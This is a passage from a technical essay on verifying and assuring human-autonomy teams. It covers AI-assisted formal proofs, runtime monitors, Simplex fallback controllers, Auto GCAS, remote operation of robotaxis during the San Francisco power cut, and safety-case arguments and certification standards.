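One group at the workshop suggested choosing methods by rating a system from 0 to 5 on ten characteristics, including how open its surroundings are, how complex its perception is and how quickly a person would have to take over. Engineers could rate each method on the same scales and look for a match. The group rated its example systems but had not yet rated the methods, and it calls its scores subjective, so for now the scheme is mainly useful as a checklist.

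*Trustworthy Autonomous Systems through Verifiability* (Mousavi, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2022) proposes a store of verified components, each supplied with its models and evidence, in which every update triggers new checks. This would help engineers reuse evidence, though they would still have to check that a component's assumptions hold in their own team. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) argues that even corroboration may not be enough for systems that work in varied conditions, and that checking should continue while they operate.

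### When proof becomes cheap

In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. Dozens of AI agents produced the proof in 11 days. Mathematicians had expected it to take years, and The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that one of them had a five-year grant for the work.

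The proof contains 29,500 intermediate theorems and 13 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that computers can check. People can trust it without reading it all because a small program, the kernel, checks every step. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, versions of the kernel exist in several programming languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in another.

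The agents' first attempts failed because they lost track of the project. They succeeded with a platform that maintained a graph of theorem statements and kept each statement separate from its proof, so that many agents could work in parallel. The statements served much the same purpose as contracts between the parts of a machine. Decomposition is easier in mathematics, however, because a theorem stays true regardless of the other theorems, whereas an operator's behaviour may change in response to the machine.

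AI is also making it cheaper to prove properties of software. Inc. Russia reports that an AI tool verified the Signal messaging app's protocol in half a day for less than $500, whereas a similar task had taken three specialists five months. Logical Intelligence (2026) reports that its AI agent scored 94% on VeriSoftBench, a benchmark of real-world software verification.

Proofs also need maintenance. *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (Ochem, 2026) describes a program that had been fully proved seven years earlier. The code was still correct, but the latest version of the proof tool could no longer prove it, and repairing the proof would have taken several days. Ochem gave the job to an AI agent and found this effective, partly because the code already contained its specifications and much of the reasoning. For a team whose software changes every month, easy repairs might matter more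 than an easy first proof.

Engineers still have to decide what to prove. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, and Anthropic used a program to confirm that the agents had proved the same statement as the one in Lean's main mathematical library, but no library contains an agreed statement of what it means for a drone and its pilot to be safe. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, points out that someone has to specify how software should behave before an AI can prove that it does. Inc. Russia reports that the founders of Proofcraft, a verification company, warned that AI-written specifications may give developers a false sense of security. It also reports that another company, Antithesis, spent millions of dollars on formal verification and then found more flaws by testing.

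Specifications and models now seem to be the scarcer part of verification, at least for human-autonomy teams. In the handover study, the model checker took less than a minute to check each requirement once it had built the model. The estimate fell from almost 100% to 88% because the researchers corrected the model after watching people take a table leg from a real robot. An AI could probably have rewritten the model in minutes, but it could not have deduced from the design that the sensors would miss the person's pull in seven of 98 handovers.

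Proofs that can be repeated quickly can make those measurements more useful. By repeating a proof with different assumptions, engineers might find that a drone is safe as long as its pilot responds within nine seconds. The trials then need to establish only how often pilots take longer than that. Engineers could also have two people write the same specification separately, use Roy and Huang's method to find a run on which the versions disagree, and ask the operator to judge that run. This would miss any mistake that both people made.

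## Monitoring in operation and handing control to the operator

Trials can measure how often trained pilots miss a nine-second limit, but they cannot predict whether a particular pilot at the end of a long shift will miss it. Nor can tests establish whether assumptions about brakes, cameras and weather will hold on a given day. A program therefore has to check the assumptions behind the proof while the machine is operating, and the designers must decide beforehand what the machine does when an assumption fails.

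### From a formula to a monitor

A runtime monitor reads the machine's signals as they arrive and keeps track of what the formula still requires. Take a version of the dressing robot's rule about lost tracking that allows a short delay. Whenever the robot loses track of the user, its arm must be still within two steps:

$$\mathbf{G}(\text{lost} \rightarrow \mathbf{F}_{[0,2]}\,\text{still})$$

The monitor does not need to store the whole trace. Each loss of tracking creates a duty, $\mathbf{F}_{[0,2]}\,\text{still}$, which the monitor rewrites at every step:

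$$\mathbf{F}_{[0,n]}\,q \ \longrightarrow\ \begin{cases} \text{met} & \text{if } q \text{ holds now} \\ \mathbf{F}_{[0,n-1]}\,q \text{ from the next step} & \text{if } q \text{ does not hold and } n > 0 \\ \text{broken} & \text{if } q \text{ does not hold and } n = 0 \end{cases}$$

If several duties are open at once, the monitor keeps only the most urgent, because an arm that meets that one meets the rest.

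| Step | Tracking | Arm | Remaining duty | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Working | Moving | None | Undecided |
| 1 | Lost | Moving | Be still within two more steps | Undecided |
| 2 | Lost | Moving | Be still at the next step | Undecided |
| 3 | Working | Moving | None, as the time has run out | Broken |

Tools can generate such programs from the specification. Chakraborty and colleagues note that FRET supports R2U2, a runtime monitoring tool. They also describe how Rafiq and others, in work on assisted dressing, combine runtime checks with software that adjusts the robot's behaviour during the task.

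The verdict stays "undecided" for most of the table because a monitor can check only the trace so far. The verdicts it can ever reach depend on the formula.

| Requirement | Can a finite trace refute it? | Can a finite trace confirm it? |
|---|---|---|
| The robot never moves while the operator holds the stop button | Yes | No |
| The load eventually arrives | No | Yes |
| Every call from a car eventually gets an answer | No | No |
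| Every call gets an answer within 60 seconds | Yes | No |

A monitor for the third requirement would never reach a verdict, so the operators' answers need a deadline, as the storeroom delivery did.

A "broken" verdict also comes too late to prevent the violation. For quantities such as distance, engineers can compute the *robustness* of a requirement, which is how far the system is from breaking it. If a robot must stay at least 0.40 metres from a worker and its last three distances were 1.2, 0.8 and 0.5 metres, the robustness has fallen from 0.8 to 0.4 to 0.1 metres. The requirement still holds, but the robot will probably break it soon.

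Some assumptions are hard to monitor. For example, a car can check that its camera's error stays within the assumed limit only by comparing the camera's output with a second sensor's.

When a monitor finds a broken assumption, the mildest remedy is to change the machine's behaviour so that the proof works with a weaker assumption. Suppose a proof relies on a car stopping within 40 metres. At 20 m/s, the brakes must slow the car by at least 5 m/s every second. If they manage only 3 m/s every second on a wet road, the car would need 67 metres. If it slows to 15 m/s, it needs 37.5 metres, and the guarantee holds again.

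### A simple controller in reserve

Sometimes no such adjustment is possible, or the fault is in the controller itself. In the Simplex arrangement, a complex controller runs the machine in normal conditions and may contain neural networks that nobody can verify. A simple, verified controller is on standby for a limited task, such as braking in a straight line. A switch selects which controller runs the machine.

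The switch has to act while the simple controller can still recover. Let $R$ be the set of states from which the simple controller can keep the machine safe. Let $\mathrm{Reach}_\tau(x)$ be every state the machine could pass through in the next $\tau$ seconds from its present state $x$, whatever the complex controller does. The complex controller may continue only if

$$\mathrm{Reach}_\tau(x) \subseteq R$$

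The time $\tau$ covers the gap until the next check plus the delay in switching. If the test fails at one check, the previous check has already shown that the simple controller will still be able to recover the machine when it takes over. The proof therefore assumes nothing about the complex controller beyond the physical limits of the machine.

For example, suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle, and its brakes slow it by 5 m/s every second. Checks occur every 0.1 seconds, detection takes 0.3 seconds, and switching takes 0.2 seconds, so $\tau = 0.6$ seconds. In the worst case, the complex controller accelerates the car at 3 m/s² throughout that time.

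| Allowance | Metres |
|---|---|
| Travel during the 0.6-second delay | 12.5 |
| Braking from 21.8 m/s, the speed the car has reached by then | 47.5 |
| Error in the measured distance | 2 |
| **Distance at which to switch** | **62** |

An engineer who assumed a constant speed during the delay would calculate a switching distance of 54 metres. In the worst case, a car that switched there would hit the obstacle at about 9 m/s. Switching at 100 metres would be safe too, but the car would brake needlessly so often that its owners might turn the system off. The switch also needs a stricter threshold for giving control back, perhaps 80 metres, or control could pass rapidly back and forth between the two controllers.

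### A fighter that pulls itself up

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) works much like Simplex, with the pilot in place of the complex controller. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) explains that the system locates the aircraft by GPS, compares its projected path with a digital terrain map, and starts an automatic recovery at the last instant. It is meant for pilots who have passed out under high g-forces, lost their sense of which way is up, or become fixated on a target. Ground collisions account for about half of F-16 losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

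Auto GCAS activates late by design. According to Air Combat Command, it must prevent ground collisions and should activate only when needed to do so. Fighter pilots fly low on purpose, and a system that kept interrupting them would be hazardous. Uber's one-second delay in Tempe also guarded against false alarms, but the chance to brake could pass before the delay ended. Defence Blog reports that the pilot can override Auto GCAS.

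JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* reports that in December 2026 the manufacturer credited the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gave the same figures in November 2024, counting from late 2014, when the system entered service. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, and estimates that the system can prevent 98% of ground collisions. The system has been on the F-35 since 2019, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the Navy is about to adopt it.

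A count of saves leaves out both needless recoveries and crashes the system failed to prevent, so it cannot confirm the 98% figure. Still, each save is fairly direct evidence that the system works, since an aircraft diving at the ground with an unconscious pilot has few other ways to survive.

Taiwan's F-16Vs did not yet have Auto GCAS in December 2025, when one of their pilots passed out. NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) reports that the aircraft fell from 20,000 to 6,000 feet before repeated radio calls from another pilot woke him. If the aircraft was descending at 200 m/s, it was about nine seconds from the sea. The article also quotes a former F-16 pilot, who warns that Auto GCAS relies on data from the mission computer and cannot act if that computer has failed. A reserve controller that depends on the same data as the main one can fail along with it.

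### Checking an instruction before acting on it

An operator can also give an order that the machine cannot carry out safely. In *Reachability-based Temporal Logic Verification for Reliable LLM-guided Human-Autonomy Teaming*, Choi, Pant and colleagues (2026) built a filter that checks plain-English orders before the machine sets off. A language model translates the order into signal temporal logic, and the filter splits the formula into parts. For each part, it computes the *backward reachable tube*, the set of starting states from which the machine can meet the requirement despite disturbances. If the machine's present state is outside the tube for any part, the filter rejects the mission, and the language model explains to the operator which part was impossible.

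In one test, a simulated school bus had to leave at 8:30 and reach three pick-up points within 30 minutes. The third was beyond a school zone that was closed until 9:00. ChatGPT-4o rated the mission feasible, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 rated it possibly feasible. The filter rejected it. Today's models are much stronger and might well detect the problem, but a calculated answer would still be useful.

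In another test, the researchers altered a drone's mission so that it had to be in two places at once. The filter identified which of eight parts was faulty, and the language model suggested visiting the places one after the other.

Splitting the formula can cause errors in both directions. The filter replaces "stay out of the zone until you reach the goal" with something stricter:

$$\neg z\ \mathbf{U}_{[a,b)}\ g \ \longrightarrow\ \mathbf{G}_{[0,b)}\,\neg z \,\wedge\, \mathbf{F}_{[a,b)}\,g$$

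The drone must now avoid the zone for the whole period, so the filter could reject a feasible mission that crosses the zone after reaching the goal. More dangerously, it could also accept an impossible mission. Suppose a drone has 30 seconds to visit two sites, each 25 seconds away in opposite directions. It can reach either site in time but not both, so the filter would pass each part of the mission even though the whole is impossible. Choi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in a footnote and plan to fix it.

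The filter also cannot detect when a feasible formula differs in meaning from what the operator said. ChatGPT-4o's translation kept the bus out of a construction zone for the first 26 time steps, although work there was not due to start until the next day. If another route exists, the filter does not catch this kind of mistake. Because the check runs before the mission, the drone still needs a monitor for wind or obstacles that appear on the way.

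### The operator as the fallback

Auto GCAS rescues a pilot who has stopped responding, but most teams rely on the operator to rescue the machine. Suppose the car in the Simplex example can first detect an obstacle at 150 metres and keeps to a steady 20 m/s. Allowing 40 metres for braking and 2 for sensor error, the operator has

$$\frac{150 - 40 - 2}{20} = 5.4 \text{ seconds}$$

to notice the alert, understand it and start braking. If the simple controller is standing by to brake at 62 metres, the operator has 4.4 seconds before it steps in. An average response of four seconds would be too slow for either purpose, because many responses take longer than the average. Engineers need to know how often the operator misses the deadline, and how often a response in time is the right one.

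Companies that run driverless vehicles publish little about how quickly a person responds when a vehicle requests help. In February 2026, US senator Edward Markey asked seven of them for their average and worst-case response times. Aurora (2026), the trucking company's reply, gives no figure. Tesla's reply doesn't answer the question, and May Mobility's gives a delay of 100 to 140 milliseconds for the radio link. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, told Markey that advice reaches the car within "a matter of seconds" on average. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) puts the median one-way delay at 150 milliseconds for operators in the United States and 250 for those abroad. A car moving at 20 m/s covers 3 metres in 150 milliseconds, which is tolerable, but this delay doesn't include the time a person needs to understand the car's request.

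An operator's prompt answer can also be wrong. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes a Waymo car that stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas, on 12 January. The car sent a query to a remote operator in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The operator replied "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt.

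Waymo says its cars can reject bad advice, and every other company Senator Markey questioned made a similar claim. His office thinks the Austin incident casts doubt on that claim. A car can reject a suggested path that would hit a cyclist it has detected, but it has much less basis for rejecting an operator's answer when it requested help because its own assessment was uncertain. Waiting would have done almost no harm in the Austin incident, so the designers could require a second operator to agree before any car passes a possible school bus.

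### One operator and forty vehicles

An operator who responds well to one vehicle may have dozens to look after. Suppose 40 vehicles each ask for help every two hours, and each request takes 1.5 minutes. The operator gets 20 requests an hour, which take 30 minutes, so the operator is busy half the time. If requests arrive at random and the time each one takes varies widely, the average wait before the operator starts on a request is roughly

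$$\text{wait} = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho} \times 1.5 \text{ minutes}$$

where $\rho$ is the fraction of time the operator is busy.

| Each vehicle asks every | Work per hour | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 30 minutes | 1.5 minutes |
| 75 minutes | 48 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 120 minutes | No steady value, as demand is twice capacity |

An operator who is busy 80% of the time looks efficiently employed, but vehicles wait four times as long as they do at 50%.

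In the last row, the queue stops growing only because stationary vehicles make no new requests. The operator can answer 40 requests an hour, so each of the 40 vehicles gets one answer an hour. Each vehicle drives for 30 minutes between requests, so it spends the other 30 minutes waiting. At any moment, about 20 vehicles are standing still.

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote operators on duty for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43. Requests usually take seconds, so this ratio does not by itself indicate a shortage. The company also told Markey that its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before anyone answers. Sharing requests among 70 people smooths out random peaks, but it helps much less when one event causes hundreds of cars to send requests at once.

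### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote operator to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and a spike in these requests created a backlog.

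According to Waymo (2026), a filing to the state regulator, the cars had no notable trouble in the first hours. At about 5 p.m., requests began to far exceed their usual volume and answers slowed. Some cars waited at junctions for a reply, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. The count includes stops in ordinary traffic jams as well as at dark signals, so it isn't a direct measure of the delay in human answers. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, probably confuses stops with cars when it writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled.

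SFCTA also reports that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. The city's emergency staff called Waymo's hotline 31 times and once waited 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

Accounts of the cause differ. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports that the cars lost contact when the mobile network failed, whereas Waymo's filing attributes the problem to the volume of requests. The cause affects the choice of remedy, because adding operators would not help cars that cannot reach them.

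Waymo's design assumed that somebody would answer the cars' requests promptly, and that assumption failed for most of an hour before the company suspended the service. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals, which is in effect a runtime monitor for the assumption. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. This reduces human checking, but that is probably better than leaving cars queued and stationary.

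These fixes are specific to power cuts. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) describes gridlock involving Waymo cars during the Fourth of July celebrations. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that California ordered the company off its freeways in November after incidents in construction zones. Neither report attributes these problems to slow responses from operators. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), the robotics researcher Missy Cummings calls for regulators to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. The engineer Philip Koopman wants proof that robotaxis could cope with an earthquake.

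### Stopping or handing over

Stopping is safer than handing control to the operator when the machine can reach a state that will stay safe until help arrives. Handing over control is safer when stopping would create a hazard and the operator has enough time and information to do better. Often neither condition holds, and the machine then needs to be able to reach a place where it can stop without the operator's help.

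| Situation | Safer response |
|---|---|
| A factory arm loses track of a nearby worker | Stop |
| A truck on a freeway asks for help and nobody answers | Leave the freeway, then stop |
| A drone loses its radio link above a busy road | Fly to a checked landing site |
| A dressing robot detects a fault while the user's arm is in a sleeve | Stop pulling, hold the garment loosely and call a carer |
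| A car is unsure about a closed road, and is already parked | Wait for the operator |
| A fighter is seconds from the ground and its pilot is not responding | Recover automatically |

Aurora's trucks follow the second row. The company says that a missing answer should not affect safety, because the truck would make a manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo's cars at the dark junctions waited where they were. In his commentary *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Smith distinguishes a car that reaches a genuinely low-risk state from one that pauses in an active lane in a way no human driver would. He says the second kind arguably should not count as fully able to manage without a person.

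Giving the operator more direct control only partly solves the problem. Tesla lets its remote operators drive a car at up to 10 mph as a last resort. That could clear a blocked junction, but driving takes an operator far longer than answering yes or no, and operators are short of time in a power cut.

Smith also noticed that some of the stranded robotaxis were blocking others, so an operator might have to free particular cars first. A stop that is safe for one car on a quiet street may not be safe when hundreds of cars stop within an hour. Engineers therefore need to check the fallback for the whole fleet, using a model that includes the ambulances.

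## Arguing that the whole team is safe enough to deploy

By the time a drone and its pilot are ready for service, the engineers may have a hazard analysis, several proofs, thousands of simulated flights and a few dozen trials with pilots. Someone still has to explain why this evidence justifies deployment, and an assurance case sets out that explanation as a structured argument.

### The parts of a case

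A *claim* is a statement that could turn out false, such as "the drone always has enough charge for a controlled landing". The *argument* explains why the evidence supports the claim, usually by splitting the claim into smaller ones. *Evidence* can be a proof, a trial or an expert's judgement. The *context* is the set of conditions in which the claim is meant to hold, including the operational design domain.

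A *defeater* is a reason the argument might fail. It can contradict the claim (a drone's battery ran flat last week), cast doubt on the evidence (the testers used new batteries), or challenge the inference from the evidence to the claim (tests in July are weak evidence for how the drones will perform in January).

Engineers often draw the safety case as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom.

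### A case for the drone and its pilot

One hazard of the delivery drone was being in the air without enough charge for a controlled landing. Its autopilot lands when the charge falls to 15%, unless the pilot has taken manual control. Suppose the context is daylight, wind of up to 10 m/s and a pilot on a two-hour shift. This part of the case might look like this:

| Branch | Claim | Support | Possible defeater |
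|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Outside manual control, the autopilot starts to land at 15% charge | Proof, on a model of the software | The software does not match the model |
| Machine | A charge of 15% is enough for a controlled landing | Trial of 300 landings | The testers used new batteries |
| Operator | A pilot who gets a low-charge alert starts to land within 20 seconds | Trial in a simulator | The pilots were expecting an alert |
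| Operator | Pilots stay this alert for a whole shift | Judgement of human-factors specialists | Nobody has observed a real shift |
| Interaction | In manual control, the pilot gets an alert at 15% charge | Proof, on a model of both members | The radio link delays the alert |
| Interaction | Pilots in manual control know that they must land the drone themselves | Trial of handovers at low charge | Months of automatic landings change what pilots expect |
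| Interaction | Pilots do not watch less closely as the autopilot improves | Judgement, until flight records can replace it | The drone does not record where pilots look |

Labelling each row as a proof, a trial or a judgement stops readers from assuming that the trials and judgements are as certain as the proofs. The conclusion about the team depends partly on an opinion about how alert pilots are near the end of a shift, and better model checking would not change that.

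### The case without its interaction branch

If someone deleted the three interaction rows, the case would still look complete, with good evidence for the machine and for the pilot. Suppose that in an earlier version of the drone, the low-charge alert sounded only when the autopilot began its own landing. Let $b$ mean that the charge is at or below 15%, $m$ that the pilot has manual control, $a$ that the alert sounds and $l$ that the drone starts to land. With times in seconds, the two branches establish

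$$\mathbf{G}(b \wedge \neg m \rightarrow l) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbf{G}(a \rightarrow \mathbf{F}_{[0,20]}\,l)$$

and the case concludes that the drone always starts to land in time:

$$\mathbf{G}(b \rightarrow \mathbf{F}_{[0,20]}\,l)$$

Now the pilot takes manual control, and the charge falls to 15%. The autopilot's claim does not apply because $m$ is true, and the pilot's does not apply because no alert has sounded. Both claims are true throughout the flight, but the drone's battery still runs out in the air.

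A reviewer could check the proof and the trial line by line without finding a fault, and ten times as many trials would not help. The argument is invalid because its conclusion doesn't follow from its claims. The missing claim is

$$\mathbf{G}(b \wedge m \rightarrow a)$$

With this claim added, the conclusion follows. At low charge, the autopilot lands at once if it has control. If the pilot has control, the alert sounds and the pilot starts to land within 20 seconds. The claim is easy to leave out when one group writes the machine's branch and another writes the operator's, because it is part of neither branch.

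### Keeping the case up to date

A safety case describes one version of a team, but drone software may change every month. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, November 2025) proposes a way to link formal verification results to the argument, so that the argument changes when the results do. It cites a survey which found that engineers mostly maintain safety cases by hand, at high cost and with frequent errors.

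The example is a wheeled robot that measures radiation at four points in a nuclear store. A program called a safety wrapper sits between the commands and the wheels. The wrapper slows the robot when radiation exceeds one threshold and halts it above a higher one. Once halted, the robot waits for retrieval.

The safety argument uses two kinds of model checking. One tool, FDR4, checked models of the controllers written in RoboChart, a modelling language for robots. One requirement was that the wrapper never answer a radiation reading with the wrong speed. A wrapper that froze after the reading would meet that requirement, so the argument must also show that the wrapper cannot get stuck. FDR4 confirmed this on a model with 209 states. The other tool, PRISM, calculates probabilities, such as the chance that the robot enters a forbidden zone.

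Whenever an engineer saves a changed list of properties, the new software, PRISM2GSN, reruns PRISM and rewrites the argument with the new results. The top claim is that the robot satisfies all the listed properties. Below it is one claim per property, with the formula as context and PRISM's result as evidence. This spares engineers the tedious copying of results by hand and the errors it causes.

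The researchers have built only this design stage so far. In the planned second stage, monitors would reopen a claim when one of its assumptions fails during operation, or when confidence in the claim drops below a set level, such as 0.95. In the third stage, engineers would respond to an update by sorting claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, then renewing evidence according to its cost and the claim's importance for safety. For now, people have to insert the tags these stages need and link the RoboChart results by hand.

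Automatic updating also preserves mistakes in the formulas. According to its description, one of the properties guarantees that warning-level radiation always triggers the slower mode. The published formula is

$$P_{\geq 1}\big[\mathbf{F}(\text{radiation} = \text{warning} \wedge \text{mode} = \text{caution})\big]$$

This formula requires the combination to occur at some point in the mission. A robot that slowed down for one warning would satisfy it even if it ignored the next, and a mission that met no radiation would violate it. PRISM2GSN would recheck the formula after every change without detecting that it differs from the description. The generated argument also doesn't explain why these properties are enough to prevent the robot's hazards, so nothing in it would show that a property had been forgotten.

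The operator plays a very small part in this case, mainly as a source of commands for the wrapper to block in its two cautious modes. Blocking them is a reasonable defence against a bad command, but the robot halts where the radiation is highest, and the plan allows for manual retrieval. If a person has to fetch it, the design has moved the hazard from the robot to that person. A branch of the case on interaction would have to show that the retrieval is safe.

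### How confident to be

Suppose the engineers are 95% confident in each of the seven claims in the drone's case. If their doubts are independent, they can be only $0.95^7 \approx 70\%$ confident that all seven are true. If at most one claim can be false, the figure falls to 65%. If one underlying mistake would make all seven false together, it stays at 95%. Confidence in the whole case therefore depends heavily on how the doubts are related, which engineers rarely know.

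Abeywickrama and colleagues name three methods that their confidence monitors might use. A Bayesian belief network records how the claims depend on each other and updates their probabilities as evidence arrives. Dempster–Shafer theory separates ignorance from doubt, so an engineer might assign 0.6 to a claim being true and 0.1 to its being false, and leave 0.3 unassigned for lack of testing. The Baconian method lists reasons for doubt and counts how many the evidence has eliminated, such as eight out of ten.

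Each method can mislead. The numbers in a Bayesian network often come from the same experts whose judgement is in question. An analyst can improve the Baconian count by listing doubts that are easy to resolve, while a more thorough search for doubts can make it worse. These methods are probably most useful for finding the claims that most need further work. A rule such as "deploy above 0.95" would encourage people to adjust the inputs until the case passed.

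### Confirmation bias

People who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to notice evidence that it is. Leveson has criticised assurance cases for this, and thinks analysts should try to show that the system is *unsafe*. The best-known example is the safety case for the RAF Nimrod, one of which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that work on the safety case had suffered from a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

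Defenders of safety cases can reply that the bias comes from people and their incentives. A company filling in a compliance checklist also wants to pass, and a checklist gives outsiders less reasoning to challenge. This is fair, but it shows only that safety cases are no worse than checklists.

Another response is to make authors record and answer defeaters, which are reasons the argument might fail. This helps with doubts they are willing to consider, but the people who wrote the Nimrod safety case would presumably have listed few. An independent team assigned to find flaws in the argument is a better safeguard, provided it gets enough time and access to the design.

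Engineers can also use a model checker on the parts of a case they have written in logic, to search for a run in which every branch claim is true and the top claim is false. It would quickly find the run in which the drone gives no alert in manual control, and its search isn't biased by an interest in the result. It can't check the claim that pilots stay alert for two hours, so human critics should concentrate on the rows that rest on judgement.

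### What certifiers ask

*Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Collins and colleagues) describes certification as a legal assessment, not a scientific one. A certificate means that the law can treat the system as safe enough. The paper adds that certification usually assumes a finite set of hazards that engineers can identify in advance and that will not change during the system's life.

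In aviation, a catastrophic failure typically has to occur less than once per billion flight hours. To show this by testing alone, a manufacturer would need about three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years. Certifiers therefore rely largely on analysis of the design and the development process. The main American rules for large aeroplanes, and the industry standards that support them, also cover the crew.

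| Rule or standard | What it covers | What it expects of the crew |
|---|---|---|
| 14 CFR 25.1309 | How often equipment failures may endanger the aircraft | The crew can correct a failure once the aircraft alerts them |
| 14 CFR 25.1302 | Clear controls and displays, and predictable equipment | The crew can intervene, and can manage their own foreseeable errors |
| ARP4754B | The process for developing aircraft and their systems | The crew may mitigate some failures |
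| ARP4761A | Safety assessment of each type of failure | Analysts state how the crew will respond and how the failure will affect them |

Neogi and colleagues point out that all four treat the aircraft as the pilot's tool. Under ARP4761A, the crew's predicted response is an input to the safety assessment, and a separate human-factors team does the analysis behind that prediction. For a familiar failure in a familiar cockpit, long experience can support the prediction. There is no such experience with pilots who share decisions with an automated copilot, so the manufacturer needs new experiments. For some failures, no human response may be possible. It is unclear, for example, what a pilot could do if the software controlling the rotors of an eight-rotor air taxi failed completely.

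After the 737 MAX crashes, a subcommittee of SAE International, the engineering body that publishes both standards, began drafting reports on how human-factors specialists and safety engineers should work together. One report, AIR7127, covers human considerations in the functional hazard assessment, the early step where analysts list the ways each function could fail and the effects of each failure. It was still a draft when Neogi and colleagues wrote in 2025.

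They also suggest how to deploy a new kind of team before anyone can foresee all its hazards. Operators could begin with work such as firefighting or hurricane relief, where the people exposed to the unknown risk stand to benefit most. The safety claim would then cover only that work while evidence for a wider claim accumulates.

### Rules for teams with AI

Europe is writing rules for such teams, but they are not yet in force. EASA's 2024 concept paper gave non-binding guidance on human-AI teaming. In November 2025 the agency published NPA 2025-07, its first proposed regulations on AI, which cover assistants and systems that cooperate with people. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation.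 Comments on the proposed third issue of the concept paper closed on 12 August.

In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests that authorities ask whether the human's expected role is realistic in both normal and abnormal conditions, and who remains responsible for a decision. An applicant who could answer both questions with evidence would have written much of the interaction branch.

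The paper also sensibly proposes that an AI tool used in safety work may not need official qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. An AI that writes proofs for a trusted program to check might therefore not need qualification, but one that writes the specification would need it unless somebody verified that the specification was right.

The matching industry standard is late. SAE and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, are writing ARP6983/ED-324, on developing and assuring aviation systems that use machine learning. In August 2025, slides by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave a target of June 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still listed the standard as a draft in late October 2026, with a new target of 31 December. A separate report, ER-43, covers human factors and is also a draft with the same target date. The split may be practical, but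 it repeats the division of labour in ARP4761A, and manufacturers will have to connect the two documents themselves.

CRUSER's *Beyond Human Error*, a short project summary from the US Naval Postgraduate School, describes a similar gap in military standards. It argues that assurance methods such as MIL-STD-882E, the Pentagon's system safety standard, are inadequate for human-machine teams with advanced autonomy. Its main criticism is that no method links the properties wanted of the whole system to software or control requirements that engineers can verify. It adds that commanders who remain responsible for a machine's behaviour will avoid even capable machines if nobody can assure that behaviour.

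The complaint is now too broad to describe research accurately, because STPA derives requirements from hazards, and contract methods can, at least for small examples, divide a team requirement among the team's members. It is more convincing as a criticism of standards, since a contractor can hardly be blamed for omitting a method that the standard doesn't require.

### One pilot awake

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot of a large airliner sleep during the cruise while the other flies alone. European rules currently require two pilots on such aircraft. EASA required the new arrangement to be at least as safe as the present one, and commissioned a study. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) examines the crew's tasks and possible emergencies, drawing on surveys, interviews and two simulator experiments. It compares what a second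 pilot contributes with what could replace that contribution.

| What an alert second pilot does | Proposed replacement | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Notices that the other pilot is incapacitated, in about 90 seconds on average in one simulation | Sensors, or visits by cabin crew | Sensors are less accurate, and cabin crew would probably notice later |
| Checks the other pilot's decisions | Software checks and self-checking | Software could cover some predictable tasks, but no full solution exists |
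| Takes over at once | Wake the sleeping pilot | Grogginess can impair a pilot for up to 35 minutes |
| Covers toilet breaks | Wait until the other pilot is ready | Pilots take a break about every two hours, and would fly alone for two to two and a half |

If the lone pilot collapsed, the autopilot might have to keep the aircraft safe for the time it took to detect the problem plus those 35 minutes. At 900 km/h, an airliner would cover nearly 550 kilometres in that time.

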